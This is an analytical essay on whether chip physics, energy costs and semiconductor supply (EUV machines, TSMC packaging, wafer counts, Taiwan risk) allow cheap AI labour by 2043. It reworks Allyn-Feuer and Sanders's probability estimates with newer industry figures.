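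A transistor is a switch controlled by a voltage. Even when it is off, a few electrons have enough heat energy to leak through. At room temperature, reducing that leakage tenfold takes a voltage change of at least 60 millivolts, whatever the transistor's shape or material, as long as it works by the usual principle. Engineers call this the 60-millivolt-per-decade limit, where a decade means a factor of ten. Making the current 100,000 times larger when the switch is on than when it is off therefore takes a change of at least 300 millivolts.

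The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage. Until leakage stopped them in the mid-2000s, engineers lowered the voltage with each generation of chips, which let them raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. Lowering this to 0.5 volts, the practical minimum according to one study, would halve the energy. Lowering it to 0.2 volts, the most efficient level in tests of small circuits, would cut the energy by a factor of 12. In theory a circuit could work at 36 millivolts, but its transistors would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the savings.

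Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith used to bound the brain's computation, also sets a minimum for the energy a chip needs to erase a bit. At room temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and erasing a bit reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times as much. Switching a present-day logic gate uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules or more, over 30,000 times the minimum. Today's chips are too far from the Landauer limit for it to explain why progress is difficult now.

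Most of the energy goes into moving data. Ho and colleagues list typical costs in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules):

| Operation | Energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 150 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | about 5,000 |
| Moving one bit off the chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes 80,000 femtojoules, more than 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. Reading the parameters once to serve many agents therefore saves energy as well as time.

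### The remaining room in silicon

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a conventional silicon processor could eventually become by adding up two kinds of energy for one four-bit operation:

Energy per operation = transistors switched × energy per switch + wires charged × wire length × capacitance per metre × voltage²

Capacitance, the amount of charge a wire takes up at a given voltage, has hardly changed in 15 years. For the number of transistors, the estimate starts from a published design for a four-bit multiplier, which needs roughly 300. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a working chip switch in any one cycle, so the minimum is about 30. The upper figure is 3,000, which allows for control circuits. The estimate uses similarly wide ranges for the other quantities, including 0.1 to 0.6 volts for voltage, and draws many random combinations from these ranges.

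The central estimate of the maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so an improvement of anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold is quite plausible.

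At recent rates, chips would reach the central limit for silicon, a 200-fold improvement in efficiency from 2023, at about the time the forecast ends. Epoch AI says that leading chips become roughly 40% more efficient each year, but also that their efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Chips would reach the limit in about 2039 at the higher rate and 2044 at the lower one. The lower rate better fits Epoch AI's example of the 2024 B200, which does about three times as much computation per watt as the 2020 A100.

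Manufacturers' plans would deliver only a small part of the possible gain in energy efficiency, and the rest has to come from design. According to Ho and colleagues, the chip industry's 2022 roadmap, which runs to 2037, projects that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres and the voltage will fall to 0.6 volts. If wires shorten in proportion to the spacing, the energy needed to charge a wire falls by a factor of only 1.7.

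Chips could use fewer transistors per operation. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. If a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, the chip uses roughly ten times that many for each operation. Removing all of this overhead and following the roadmap would together improve energy efficiency 17-fold, assuming that energy use falls in proportion to the number of transistors. The rest of the 200-fold improvement would require much smaller transistors or lower voltages than those in the roadmap. The estimate counts mainly the short wires inside arithmetic units. A language model that uses much of its energy to read memory would gain less, unless designers also move the memory closer to those units.

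Even free chips would not make every kind of AI worker affordable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that electricity for each H100, including cooling, costs about 10 cents an hour. At that rate, 25 dollars an hour would power 250 H100s, or 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If chips became 200 times as efficient, the central estimate of the limit, the same money would power 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Electricity for a worker that needed 10²⁰ FLOP/s or more would then still cost at least 50 dollars an hour. For a worker that needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would cost 10 dollars an hour at the H100's efficiency and five cents at the limit.

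Much cheaper electricity would not make it practical to meet the highest estimates of required computation either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that an AI worker needing 10²¹ FLOP/s would draw about a gigawatt at the H100's efficiency. One hundred million such workers would give off heat comparable to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### Replacements for the silicon transistor

The 200-fold estimate applies only to conventional digital chips. Ho and colleagues exclude several alternatives that avoid one or another of its assumptions:

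- Reversible circuits would recover the energy stored in a transistor instead of losing it as heat, which could in principle take them below the Landauer limit. They would need substantial redesign.
- Optical devices use light, which could carry a lot of data for little energy.
- Analogue chips represent numbers as continuous quantities, such as currents, and give up exactness in return for simpler circuits.
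- In-memory computing does the arithmetic where the data sits, often with devices called memristors, and so avoids most of the cost of moving it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add tunnel transistors, which can switch more sharply than the 60-millivolt limit allows. Factories could make them with much the same process they use today. The two favour this device, which Sanders studied for his doctorate, but they put the chance that any replacement will be ready for AI by 2043 at about 0.3%. They give a 20% chance that someone invents a better device that factories can mass-produce by about 2035, a 5% chance that it is then more than ten times better, and a 30% chance that manufacturers can scale it up in time.

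In their view, the clearest evidence is that neither the chip industry nor outside investors were putting serious money into a replacement. Quantum computing had more commercial traction than the other candidates, yet by April 2023 shares in two of its companies, D-Wave and Rigetti, had fallen 95% since going public. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also point to the time that past improvements took to reach mass production:

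| Improvement | Early prototype | Mass production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon (a stretched crystal) | 1991 | 2003 | 12 |
| Immersion lithography (printing through liquid) | 1989 | 2007 | 18 |
| Tri-gate transistors | 1987 | 2011 | 24 |
| EUV lithography (printing with extreme ultraviolet light) | early 1990s | 2020 | 25 |
| Gate-all-around transistors | 1988 | 2022 | 34 |
| Hafnium oxide insulation | 1967 | 2007 | 40 |

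A little over sixteen years remain until 2043, and of the six technologies listed, only strained silicon took less time. The list is informal, since one author wrote down the first six examples that came to mind, and the dates depend on what counts as a prototype. The start date for EUV is when companies began to invest heavily. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, finished its first prototype in 2006, 14 years before the date given for mass production. Researchers built a close relative of the tri-gate transistor in 1998, only 13 years before the tri-gate went into production. Well-funded engineers can therefore be quicker than the times in the last column, once they have a device that resembles the final product.

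All six were also refinements of silicon manufacturing. A complete replacement would need new factories, design tools and software, and would have to compete on price with an industry that has decades of experience. The experts Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote mostly agree. Ann Kelleher of Intel expected the company's next type of transistor to last for 20 years or more, and Sri Samavedam of the Belgian research centre Imec thought laboratories had probably already demonstrated the switches that would be used in 2047. Sayeef Salahuddin of Berkeley doubted that anyone had invented them yet, but he too expected transistors to remain the most important element.

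This is strong evidence against a wholesale replacement by 2043, but weaker evidence against partial changes. For example, optical links between chips could reduce the energy spent on moving data while the arithmetic stayed in silicon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require a device to be more than ten times better because it would have to overcome the advantages of established chip manufacturing quickly. A change that existing factories could adopt would not need such a margin. If a worker needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s or less, a two- or threefold gain from a modest change that kept the transistor would already be useful.

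### The grid behind the 16% estimate

To estimate the chance of cheap AI labour, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combine two sets of probabilities. The first is for the improvement in price-performance since 2023: 2% for none, 50% for about tenfold, 40% for 100-fold, 6% for 1,000-fold and 2% for 10,000-fold or more. The second assigns 10% to each of ten levels of computation per worker. They treat the two as independent, so they multiply the probabilities to get the chance of each combination.

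The table shows the cost of computing in dollars per hour for the first five rows of their grid. Bold marks the combinations they count as cheaper than a person.

| FLOP/s per worker | No gain (2%) | 10-fold (50%) | 100-fold (40%) | 1,000-fold (6%) | 10,000-fold (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or less (10%) | 25 | **2.50** | **0.25** | **0.03** | **0.003** |
| 10¹⁷ (10%) | 250 | 25 | **2.50** | **0.25** | **0.03** |
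| 10¹⁸ (10%) | 2,500 | 250 | 25 | **2.50** | **0.25** |
| 10¹⁹ (10%) | 25,000 | 2,500 | 250 | 25 | **2.50** |
| 10²⁰ (10%) | 250,000 | 25,000 | 2,500 | 250 | 25 |

The bold cells contribute 9.8 percentage points in the first row, 4.8 in the second, 0.8 in the third and 0.2 in the fourth. They add up to 15.6%, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders round to 16%. The five rows from 10²¹ upwards hold half of the total probability and contribute nothing, whatever happens to hardware.

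A diagonal of cells lies exactly on the threshold of 25 dollars an hour. The original grid shows their cost as about 30 dollars because it rounds to one digit, but dividing 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by the 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that a dollar an hour would buy after a tenfold improvement gives 25. Counting four of these cells, from the second row to the fifth, adds 9.8 percentage points and raises the result to about 25%. The one in the top left corner, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders marked with a question mark, would add another 0.2 points.

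Whether to count the borderline cells depends on what else the 25 dollars must pay for. Each cell covers an order of magnitude, so a 25-dollar cell includes costs from about 8 to 80 dollars. If computing can use all 25 dollars, about half of each borderline cell should count, which gives about 20%. If training and a robot take two thirds of the money, computing has about 8 dollars, and none of the borderline cells should count. So 16% is right for the three-way split that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest, given their probabilities.

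Physical limits hardly change the result. At the assumed prices, electricity accounts for 10 cents of the $2.50 cost of an hour of H100 use. Even if chips became free and 200 times as energy-efficient, computing would cost only about 5,000 times less than in 2023, so the 10,000-fold column is unattainable on the central estimate. Removing that column's bold cells would lower the result by only 0.8 points.

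Faster progress in hardware also has a limited effect. The grid would give 10% if a 10-fold improvement were certain, 20% if a 100-fold improvement were, and 30% if a 1,000-fold improvement were. Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, sustained for 15 years, would fall between the 100-fold and 1,000-fold cases. The computation a worker needs matters more because it is much more uncertain. Centring the ten rows on 10¹⁵ instead of 10²⁰ FLOP/s raises the result from 16% to 66% with no change to the hardware forecast.

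### What buyers pay for a fixed ability

Price lists provide evidence that does not depend on the brain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. That is at least threefold a year, compared with about 1.5-fold for the hardware. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, reports an even faster fall, of 10 to 100 times within 6 to 18 months. Part of the fall comes from better algorithms. In the grid, better algorithms move a worker up to a row with less computation, while a better chip moves it one or more columns to the right.

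How soon AI labour becomes cheap also depends on its starting price. Suppose the first AI able to do nearly all human work costs 2,500 dollars an hour. If the price fell tenfold every two years, it would reach 25 dollars after four years, so the AI would have to appear before 2039 to meet the 2043 deadline. If the price started at 250,000 dollars, the fall would take eight years, and the AI would have to appear before 2035.

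The price of a completed task can also change differently from the price of a token. Conffab lists three reasons why costs rise: customers want larger models, reasoning models write long passages of working before they answer, and an agent may take 20 to 100 turns to finish a task. The sessions in *AgentX* come from the staff of SemiAnalysis, the research firm that ran the test. In the runs with one DeepSeek model, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and the median reply had 413. An agent that made 50 such requests would process 4.4 million tokens to write about 20,000. Reusing stored results can avoid most of the computation, but every turn still adds to the bill.

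If the price per token falls tenfold while a job grows from one exchange to 50 of the same length, the job costs five times as much. The longer job is usually also a harder one that the earlier model could not have done. The cost of a typical task can therefore stay level or rise even as any given task gets cheaper. Running a full set of tests on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, cost more than 4,000 dollars according to Conffab, although older models of moderate ability had become very cheap. Human-cost parity depends on the price of the hardest ordinary work, which still requires the newest models and the most tokens. The fastest measured price declines probably overstate how quickly that work will get cheaper.

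### The grid with lower requirements

Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and current coding agents use less than that. Requirements of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s allow for an AI worker that needs considerably more computation than today's agents. With the hardware probabilities from 2023 left as they were, the grid becomes:

| FLOP/s per worker | Dollars per hour, no gain | Dollars per hour, 10-fold gain | Dollars per hour, 100-fold gain | Chance of less than 25 dollars |
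|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 2.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 100% |
| 10¹⁶ | 25 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 98% |
| 10¹⁷ | 250 | 25 | 2.50 | 48% |

If the three requirements are equally likely, the chance is 82%. Counting the cells at exactly 25 dollars raises it to 99%. Hardware progress matters only in the last row, where a tenfold gain just reaches the threshold and a 100-fold gain leaves plenty of money for training and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities to get an overall 0.4%. Replacing their 16% with 82% would raise the total to about 2% if the other nine stayed the same, including the 46% they give for building enough chips and power stations.

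## Chip factories: wafers, lithography machines and packaging

Even if chips become cheap, factories must still make enough of them. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per worker, the reference workforce of 250 million would need about 50 million wafers of H100-class chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used roughly 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025, about 12% of the world's 3.2 to 3.5 million. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 51% chance that the industry can make enough wafers by 2043.

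### From blank wafer to finished accelerator

A factory builds chips layer by layer on a blank wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it through a stencil called a mask, and then etches material away or deposits more. Many of the newest AI chips come from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, whose name refers to a manufacturing generation, not a measured width. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said in a March 2026 podcast interview that a wafer on this process goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of them with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines do the other 50.

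An EUV machine makes its light by hitting each droplet of tin three times with a laser. Mirrors focus the light on a patch of the wafer measuring 26 by 33 millimetres, and the machine then moves to the next patch. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres.

After cutting up the wafer, the manufacturer has to join each processor to its stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, so TSMC's CoWoS process places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*). TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and packages it about eight weeks before. Even a factory with spare capacity therefore needs about four months to fill an order.

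The finished packages also need testing, which now takes longer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the H100's generation, and the next generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

Very few companies can do each of these jobs:

| Product or step | Who can supply it | Time needed to add capacity |
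|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Output could grow about 30% a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| Advanced processor wafers | TSMC (about 90%), Samsung, Intel | 2 to 5 years for a new factory |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | At least 2 years for a new factory |
| CoWoS packaging | Almost entirely TSMC | 7 to 9 months for equipment to arrive |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the car industry's chip shortage to show how slowly chip factories respond to demand. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when sales collapsed in 2020, and could not get enough chips when demand returned. In 2021 the shortage reduced their output by about 11 million vehicles and their revenue by about 210 billion dollars. Cars use only about a tenth of the world's chips, and mostly older types, yet chipmakers took about three years to catch up. In late 2022, some manufacturing equipment still took 24 to 30 months to arrive.

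AI chip production has since grown much faster than this example suggests. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia was using about 20,000 wafers a year for AI chips in early 2023. The 400,000 wafers of 2025 cover four companies instead of one, but that still implies a very large increase in under three years. TSMC could supply them because it already had advanced factories making mostly phone and computer chips. The car shortage is better evidence of how long expansion takes when there are no such factories to switch over.

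### How many wafers an EUV machine can print

EUV machines may be the tightest limit on chip production in the long run, because only ASML makes them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that each machine exposes 160 wafers an hour, works 84% of the time and has to expose every wafer 20 times:

Wafers per machine per year = 160 × 8,760 × 0.84 ÷ 20 ≈ 59,000

They estimated that about 150 machines existed in 2022 and that half of them could make 2 million wafers of Nvidia chips a year. At 59,000 wafers per machine, the correct total is 4.4 million. They thought the 2 million confirmed the formula because it matched the world's actual output of 5-nanometre wafers, but the formula gives a much higher number than factories achieve.

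More recent data also suggest that 59,000 is too high. Dividing the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers of 2025 by the 250 to 300 EUV machines that Patel thinks existed by early 2026 gives about 13,000 wafers per machine. This understates what a machine can do, because some of the machines are used by memory makers or for chips on different processes, and new machines take months to install. But a forecast that assumes a typical output of 59,000 will still be too optimistic.

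Patel estimates that it takes roughly 3.5 EUV machines to supply a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips each year. A gigawatt needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips, which take 1.1 million EUV exposures. Another 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre chips and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to about 2 million exposures. He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives about 590,000 exposures a year. With the speed and uptime from the 2023 calculation, the same supply would take 1.7 machines. The gap may come from the difference between a machine's rated speed and its speed in a working factory.

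In March, Patel expected ASML to make about 70 machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, even with very aggressive expansion. That would bring the total in use to about 700 in 2030, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if the machines were used for nothing else. All the AI chips in the world needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

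Four months later, ASML announced a faster expansion. It expects capacity for about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, plans to add 30% for 2027 and is looking into adding another 30% for 2028 (ASML, 2026). Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* translates this into 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. It reports that customers have booked nearly all of the new 2027 capacity, some with down payments, and considers the 2028 expansion very likely.

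If ASML then kept making 110 machines a year, about 750 would be in use at the end of 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they could supply chips for about 215 gigawatts a year, slightly more than Patel's total. But annual production would pass 100 machines two years earlier than he expected, which matters more for the 2030s.

The supply of parts, rather than money, probably limits how many machines ASML can make. Patel puts the price of 3.5 machines at about 1.2 billion dollars, while a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about 50 billion, so buyers could afford to pay far more for the machines. The parts come from a long chain of specialists. The light source comes from San Diego and the mirrors from Carl Zeiss in Germany, where Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people make them. ASML has said that its supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies.

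According to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), ASML expects to meet demand without adding clean-room space, the dust-free halls where it assembles machines. It could presumably produce even more machines by adding space, but its suppliers would also have to expand.

### Wafers for the reference workforce

This table assumes 50 chips per wafer, as before, and shows how many wafers the workforce would need if chips became 10 or 100 times as powerful without taking up more silicon:

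| FLOP/s per worker | H100-class chips | 10 times better | 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5 million wafers | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 50 million | 5 million | 500,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 500 million | 50 million | 5 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 5 billion | 500 million | 50 million |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that computation per wafer will improve 100-fold by 2038. They derive this from their forecast for price-performance, but a lower price does not always mean more computation per wafer.

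Computation per wafer has risen unevenly. A GB300 does about two and a half times as much eight-bit arithmetic as an H100, but it contains two large pieces of silicon instead of one, so the gain per unit area is only about 25%. Patel expects Rubin to perform about three times as well as Blackwell. If it uses a similar amount of silicon, the combined gain is 3.75-fold in about four years, or roughly 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold gain would take almost 14 years from 2023. But part of the improvement may again come from shorter number formats, so this pace may not continue.

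The assumption of 50 chips per wafer may also be too high. Companies sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or about 33 for each of the 400,000 wafers. The true number per wafer is probably somewhat higher, because some of those wafers went into chips that were still in production or in storage.

Even without better chips, 50 million wafers would be within reach for lithography. Making them over five years would occupy 170 EUV machines if each processed 59,000 wafers a year, 340 at Patel's slower speed, and about 770 at the 2025 world average. Roughly 770 machines should exist in 2030. The industry would also need the factories around those machines, which would have to make about three times as many advanced wafers a year as the world did in 2025. If each worker needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, H100-class chips would take 30 times the world's 2025 supply every year for five years, so that workforce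 would depend on better chips.

### Seven levels of wafer need

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were too unsure how many wafers transformative AI would need to choose a single number, so they considered seven levels, treated each as equally likely, and guessed the chance that the industry could supply it. They assume that chips last five years, so annual production has to be a fifth of the total. The growth rates cover 15 years and start from Nvidia's 20,000 wafers a year in early 2023.

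| Wafers needed | Wafers per year | Growth needed per year | Chance of making them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 20,000 | None | 99% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 0% | 99% |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 17% | 90% |
| 10 million | 2 million | 36% | 50% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 58% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 85% | 5% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 200 million | Over 85% | 2% |

The seven chances average 51%. Combining them with similar guesses about power stations lowers the average to 46%, the figure used in the overall estimate.

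AI chip production has already passed the 1-million level, which requires 200,000 wafers a year. Production was 400,000 wafers in 2025 and is probably around 700,000 in 2026. Packaging capacity provides one estimate for 2026. TSMC's CoWoS capacity was 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and reportedly exceeded 106,000 in 2026. If it rose steadily through the year, the 2026 total would be about 1.06 million packaging wafers. In 2025 the industry had about 600,000 packaging wafers and used 400,000 logic wafers for AI. Applying the same ratio to 2026 suggests about 700,000 logic wafers. Computing sales provide a similar estimate. If sales grow 2.5-fold and each wafer provides 1.4 times as much computation, the number of wafers grows 1.8-fold, to about 720,000.

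Reports often call both logic wafers and packaging wafers "wafers", which makes them easy to confuse. A logic wafer is cut into processors, while a CoWoS packaging wafer carries interposers. Each interposer is large enough to hold processors and several memory stacks, so fewer fit on a wafer than processors do. Counting 106,000 CoWoS wafers a month as logic wafers would give an annual total of almost 1.3 million and make AI production seem much closer to the 10-million level than it is.

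Still, the 10-million level requires only 2 million wafers a year, less than three times the estimate for 2026 and well below the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers made worldwide in 2025. If AI wafer production grew 1.8-fold a year, it would reach 2 million a year in 2028. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave this level a 50% chance in 2023, which now looks much too low.

The 10% for the 100-million level may also be too low. If ASML made 110 machines a year from 2028 to 2042 and factories kept their older ones running, about 2,000 would be in use by 2043. At 13,000 wafers a year each, they could print 27 million a year, more than the 20 million this level requires. But most of those wafers would have to go to AI, and nobody has yet committed to building the factories.

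Higher chances for the middle levels hardly change the average, because each level counts for only a seventh. Raising the chance for the 1-million level to 99% and for the 10-million level to 90% increases the average from 51% to 58%. The top two levels contribute almost nothing, so the result depends a good deal on whether they should get two sevenths of the weight. Without them, the 58% would be 79%.

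In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's calculation for 2038, inference takes at most 30 million wafers. Training takes as many as a billion, but only under their high estimate of training computation, which is hard to justify. A workforce could also need hundreds of millions of wafers for inference if each worker needed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and chips became only ten times better. The highest wafer requirements are therefore possible, but giving them the same weight as the others seems too pessimistic.

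### Supply in late 2026

The scarcest part of an AI chip has changed several times. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging. TSMC expanded its packaging quickly, because packaging is simpler than making chips. Its CoWoS capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a monthly capacity of at least 200,000 for 2027, and Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates of a 227,000 target. At the 2025 ratio of logic wafers to CoWoS wafers, 200,000 a month would be enough to package about 1.6 million logic wafers a year. None of these figures comes from TSMC, which does not publish its packaging capacity.

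Logic wafers have become scarce too. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates reported by The Decoder put AI's share of that process's output at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC was slow to prepare, and its investment did not exceed its previous peak until 2025. SemiAnalysis expects the company to fall short of demand for at least two years. TSMC has been moving some 3-nanometre process steps to other factories to get a little more output from its 3-nanometre lines.

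Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC was still short of 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS packaging capacity in September. By July, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated. Tom's Hardware reports that delivery times have stretched from three to six months to as long as eight months, and that TSMC placed this year's orders without its usual bargaining over price. TSMC is also reportedly considering raising its CoWoS prices by up to 20%.

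A few other companies are taking on parts of the work:

- GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States. The contract is worth 2 billion dollars over five years, and production should increase in the first half of 2028. TSMC will still need capacity for the other packaging steps.
- Samsung makes a new Nvidia AI chip called the LPU, and has a large contract with Elon Musk to make chips for robots in Texas.
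- Musk has also said that he wants to produce a million wafers a month. According to Patel, no company makes that many on any one process.

Despite the shortages, chip production has kept growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had barely begun to ship.

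Google's TPUs also contributed to the growth. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of TPUs shipped through Broadcom, which helps design them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

### Taking over factories and building new ones

The industry can increase AI chip production in three ways: get more computation from each wafer, divert wafers from other products, or make more wafers. Diverting wafers is the quickest because the factories already exist, but it can happen only once.

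AI used about an eighth of the advanced logic wafers made in 2025. If the number of AI wafers grows 1.8-fold a year, it will exceed the entire 2025 supply by 2029. AI should run out of wafers to take from other products before then, because people will still want phones and computers, and AI data centres also need ordinary processors.

Phones and PCs still seem to have some logic-chip capacity to give up to AI, although Patel thinks they have none left. Apple takes most of TSMC's 2-nanometre wafers in 2026, and Patel himself expects its share to fall to about half the following year and then much further. But that capacity is limited. Moving a quarter of the smartphone wafers on TSMC's 3-nanometre lines to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin chips, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder. If each Rubin equals seven or eight H100s, that is about 5 million H100-equivalents, or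 15% of expected sales in 2026.

Once AI chips can take no more wafers from other products, growth in their output will depend on new factories and better chips. ASML's plans would increase the number of EUV machines in use by about 25% a year in 2027 and 2028. If computation per wafer also grew 1.4-fold a year, output could grow about 1.75-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Without additional wafers, it would grow only 1.4-fold.

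The next table shows when enough chips would be in use for the reference workforce at different growth rates. It starts from sales of 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and assumes that chips last five years and are all used for the workforce. It leaves out limits on money, memory and electricity.

| Growth in AI chip output per year | Workers need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
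| 2.5-fold | 2028 | 2031 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 1.75-fold | 2029 | 2033 | 2037 | 2041 |
| 1.4-fold | 2030 | 2036 | After 2042 | After 2042 |
| 1.2-fold | 2031 | After 2042 | After 2042 | After 2042 |

Some of these dates are only extrapolations. To keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2036, the industry would have to make more than 200 million AI wafers that year, about 70 times the world's supply of advanced wafers in 2025. Growing 1.75-fold a year until 2041 is less extreme, but it would still take about 20 million wafers a year by then. Each would have to provide about 150 times as much computation as a wafer in 2026, and few technologies improve so steadily for fifteen years.

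The dates for 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s are more robust. The industry could meet a requirement of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s by 2036 even if AI never got more wafers than in 2026, as long as chips kept improving 1.4-fold a year. If output grew only 1.2-fold a year, the industry would narrowly miss the 2043 deadline. Chip factories are therefore unlikely to prevent transformative AI by 2043 if a worker needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less, but they could easily prevent it if a worker needs 10¹⁸.

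### Older processes and Chinese factories

If a shortage of EUV machines limits production, manufacturers could return to chips that can be made with DUV machines, such as Nvidia's A100, which used a 7-nanometre process. Dwarkesh Patel suggested in an interview he hosted that old 7-nanometre lines might supply another 50 to 100 gigawatts of AI chips, since the A100 is only about three times slower than a Blackwell chip at 16-bit arithmetic.

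Dylan Patel agrees that this could happen if computing became valuable enough, but thinks it unlikely. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. A less dense process fits less computation on each chip, so more data has to travel between chips. He points out that Blackwell can run some models about 20 times faster than the H100's generation, although its arithmetic is only two or three times as fast.

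That comparison is inconclusive, because Nvidia makes both generations on similar processes. Most of the 20-fold gain must therefore come from design, including faster links between chips. Engineers could apply some of those improvements to 7-nanometre chips, though Patel thinks others would not carry over. Older lines could probably add to the supply of AI chips, using more silicon and electricity per unit of computation.

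China has the strongest reason to develop its own EUV machines, because it cannot buy them. Its 7-nanometre factories currently use DUV machines from ASML. Patel expects that by 2030 China will make its own DUV machines, perhaps about 100 a year, and will have working EUV machines that it cannot yet mass-produce. ASML took five to seven years to get from that stage to mass production. A similar delay would give China large numbers of EUV machines between about 2035 and 2037, in time to affect supply before 2043. Patel warns that forecasts so far ahead are very uncertain.

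### Dependence on Taiwan

Most of the world's advanced chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 30% chance that war will delay transformative AI beyond 2043. Their main example is an invasion of Taiwan, but the estimate covers any war, including a nuclear one. The forecasts they collected implied about a one-in-three chance of a major war before 2043. They expect the risk of war to rise as AI improves, because countries that fall behind may fear losing their economic and military position.

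An invasion could stop production without destroying any factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that nobody could run its factories by force, since they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad for materials, spare parts and software. Trade sanctions would cut those connections. If all of TSMC's output stopped, other companies could make only about a tenth of the advanced wafers the world made in 2025, or roughly 330,000 a year, which is less than AI alone used in 2025. Patel estimates that Samsung and Intel could supply 10 to 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year at the end of the decade, compared with hundreds if TSMC kept operating.

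The length of the delay would depend partly on equipment. TSMC's engineers could rebuild in places such as Arizona, but they would need new EUV machines, and Patel notes that those machines contain chips from Taiwan. The machines do not need the most advanced chips, so other factories might be able to supply replacements. Even then, replacing the capacity that TSMC built up over decades would take much longer than the two to five years needed for one factory.

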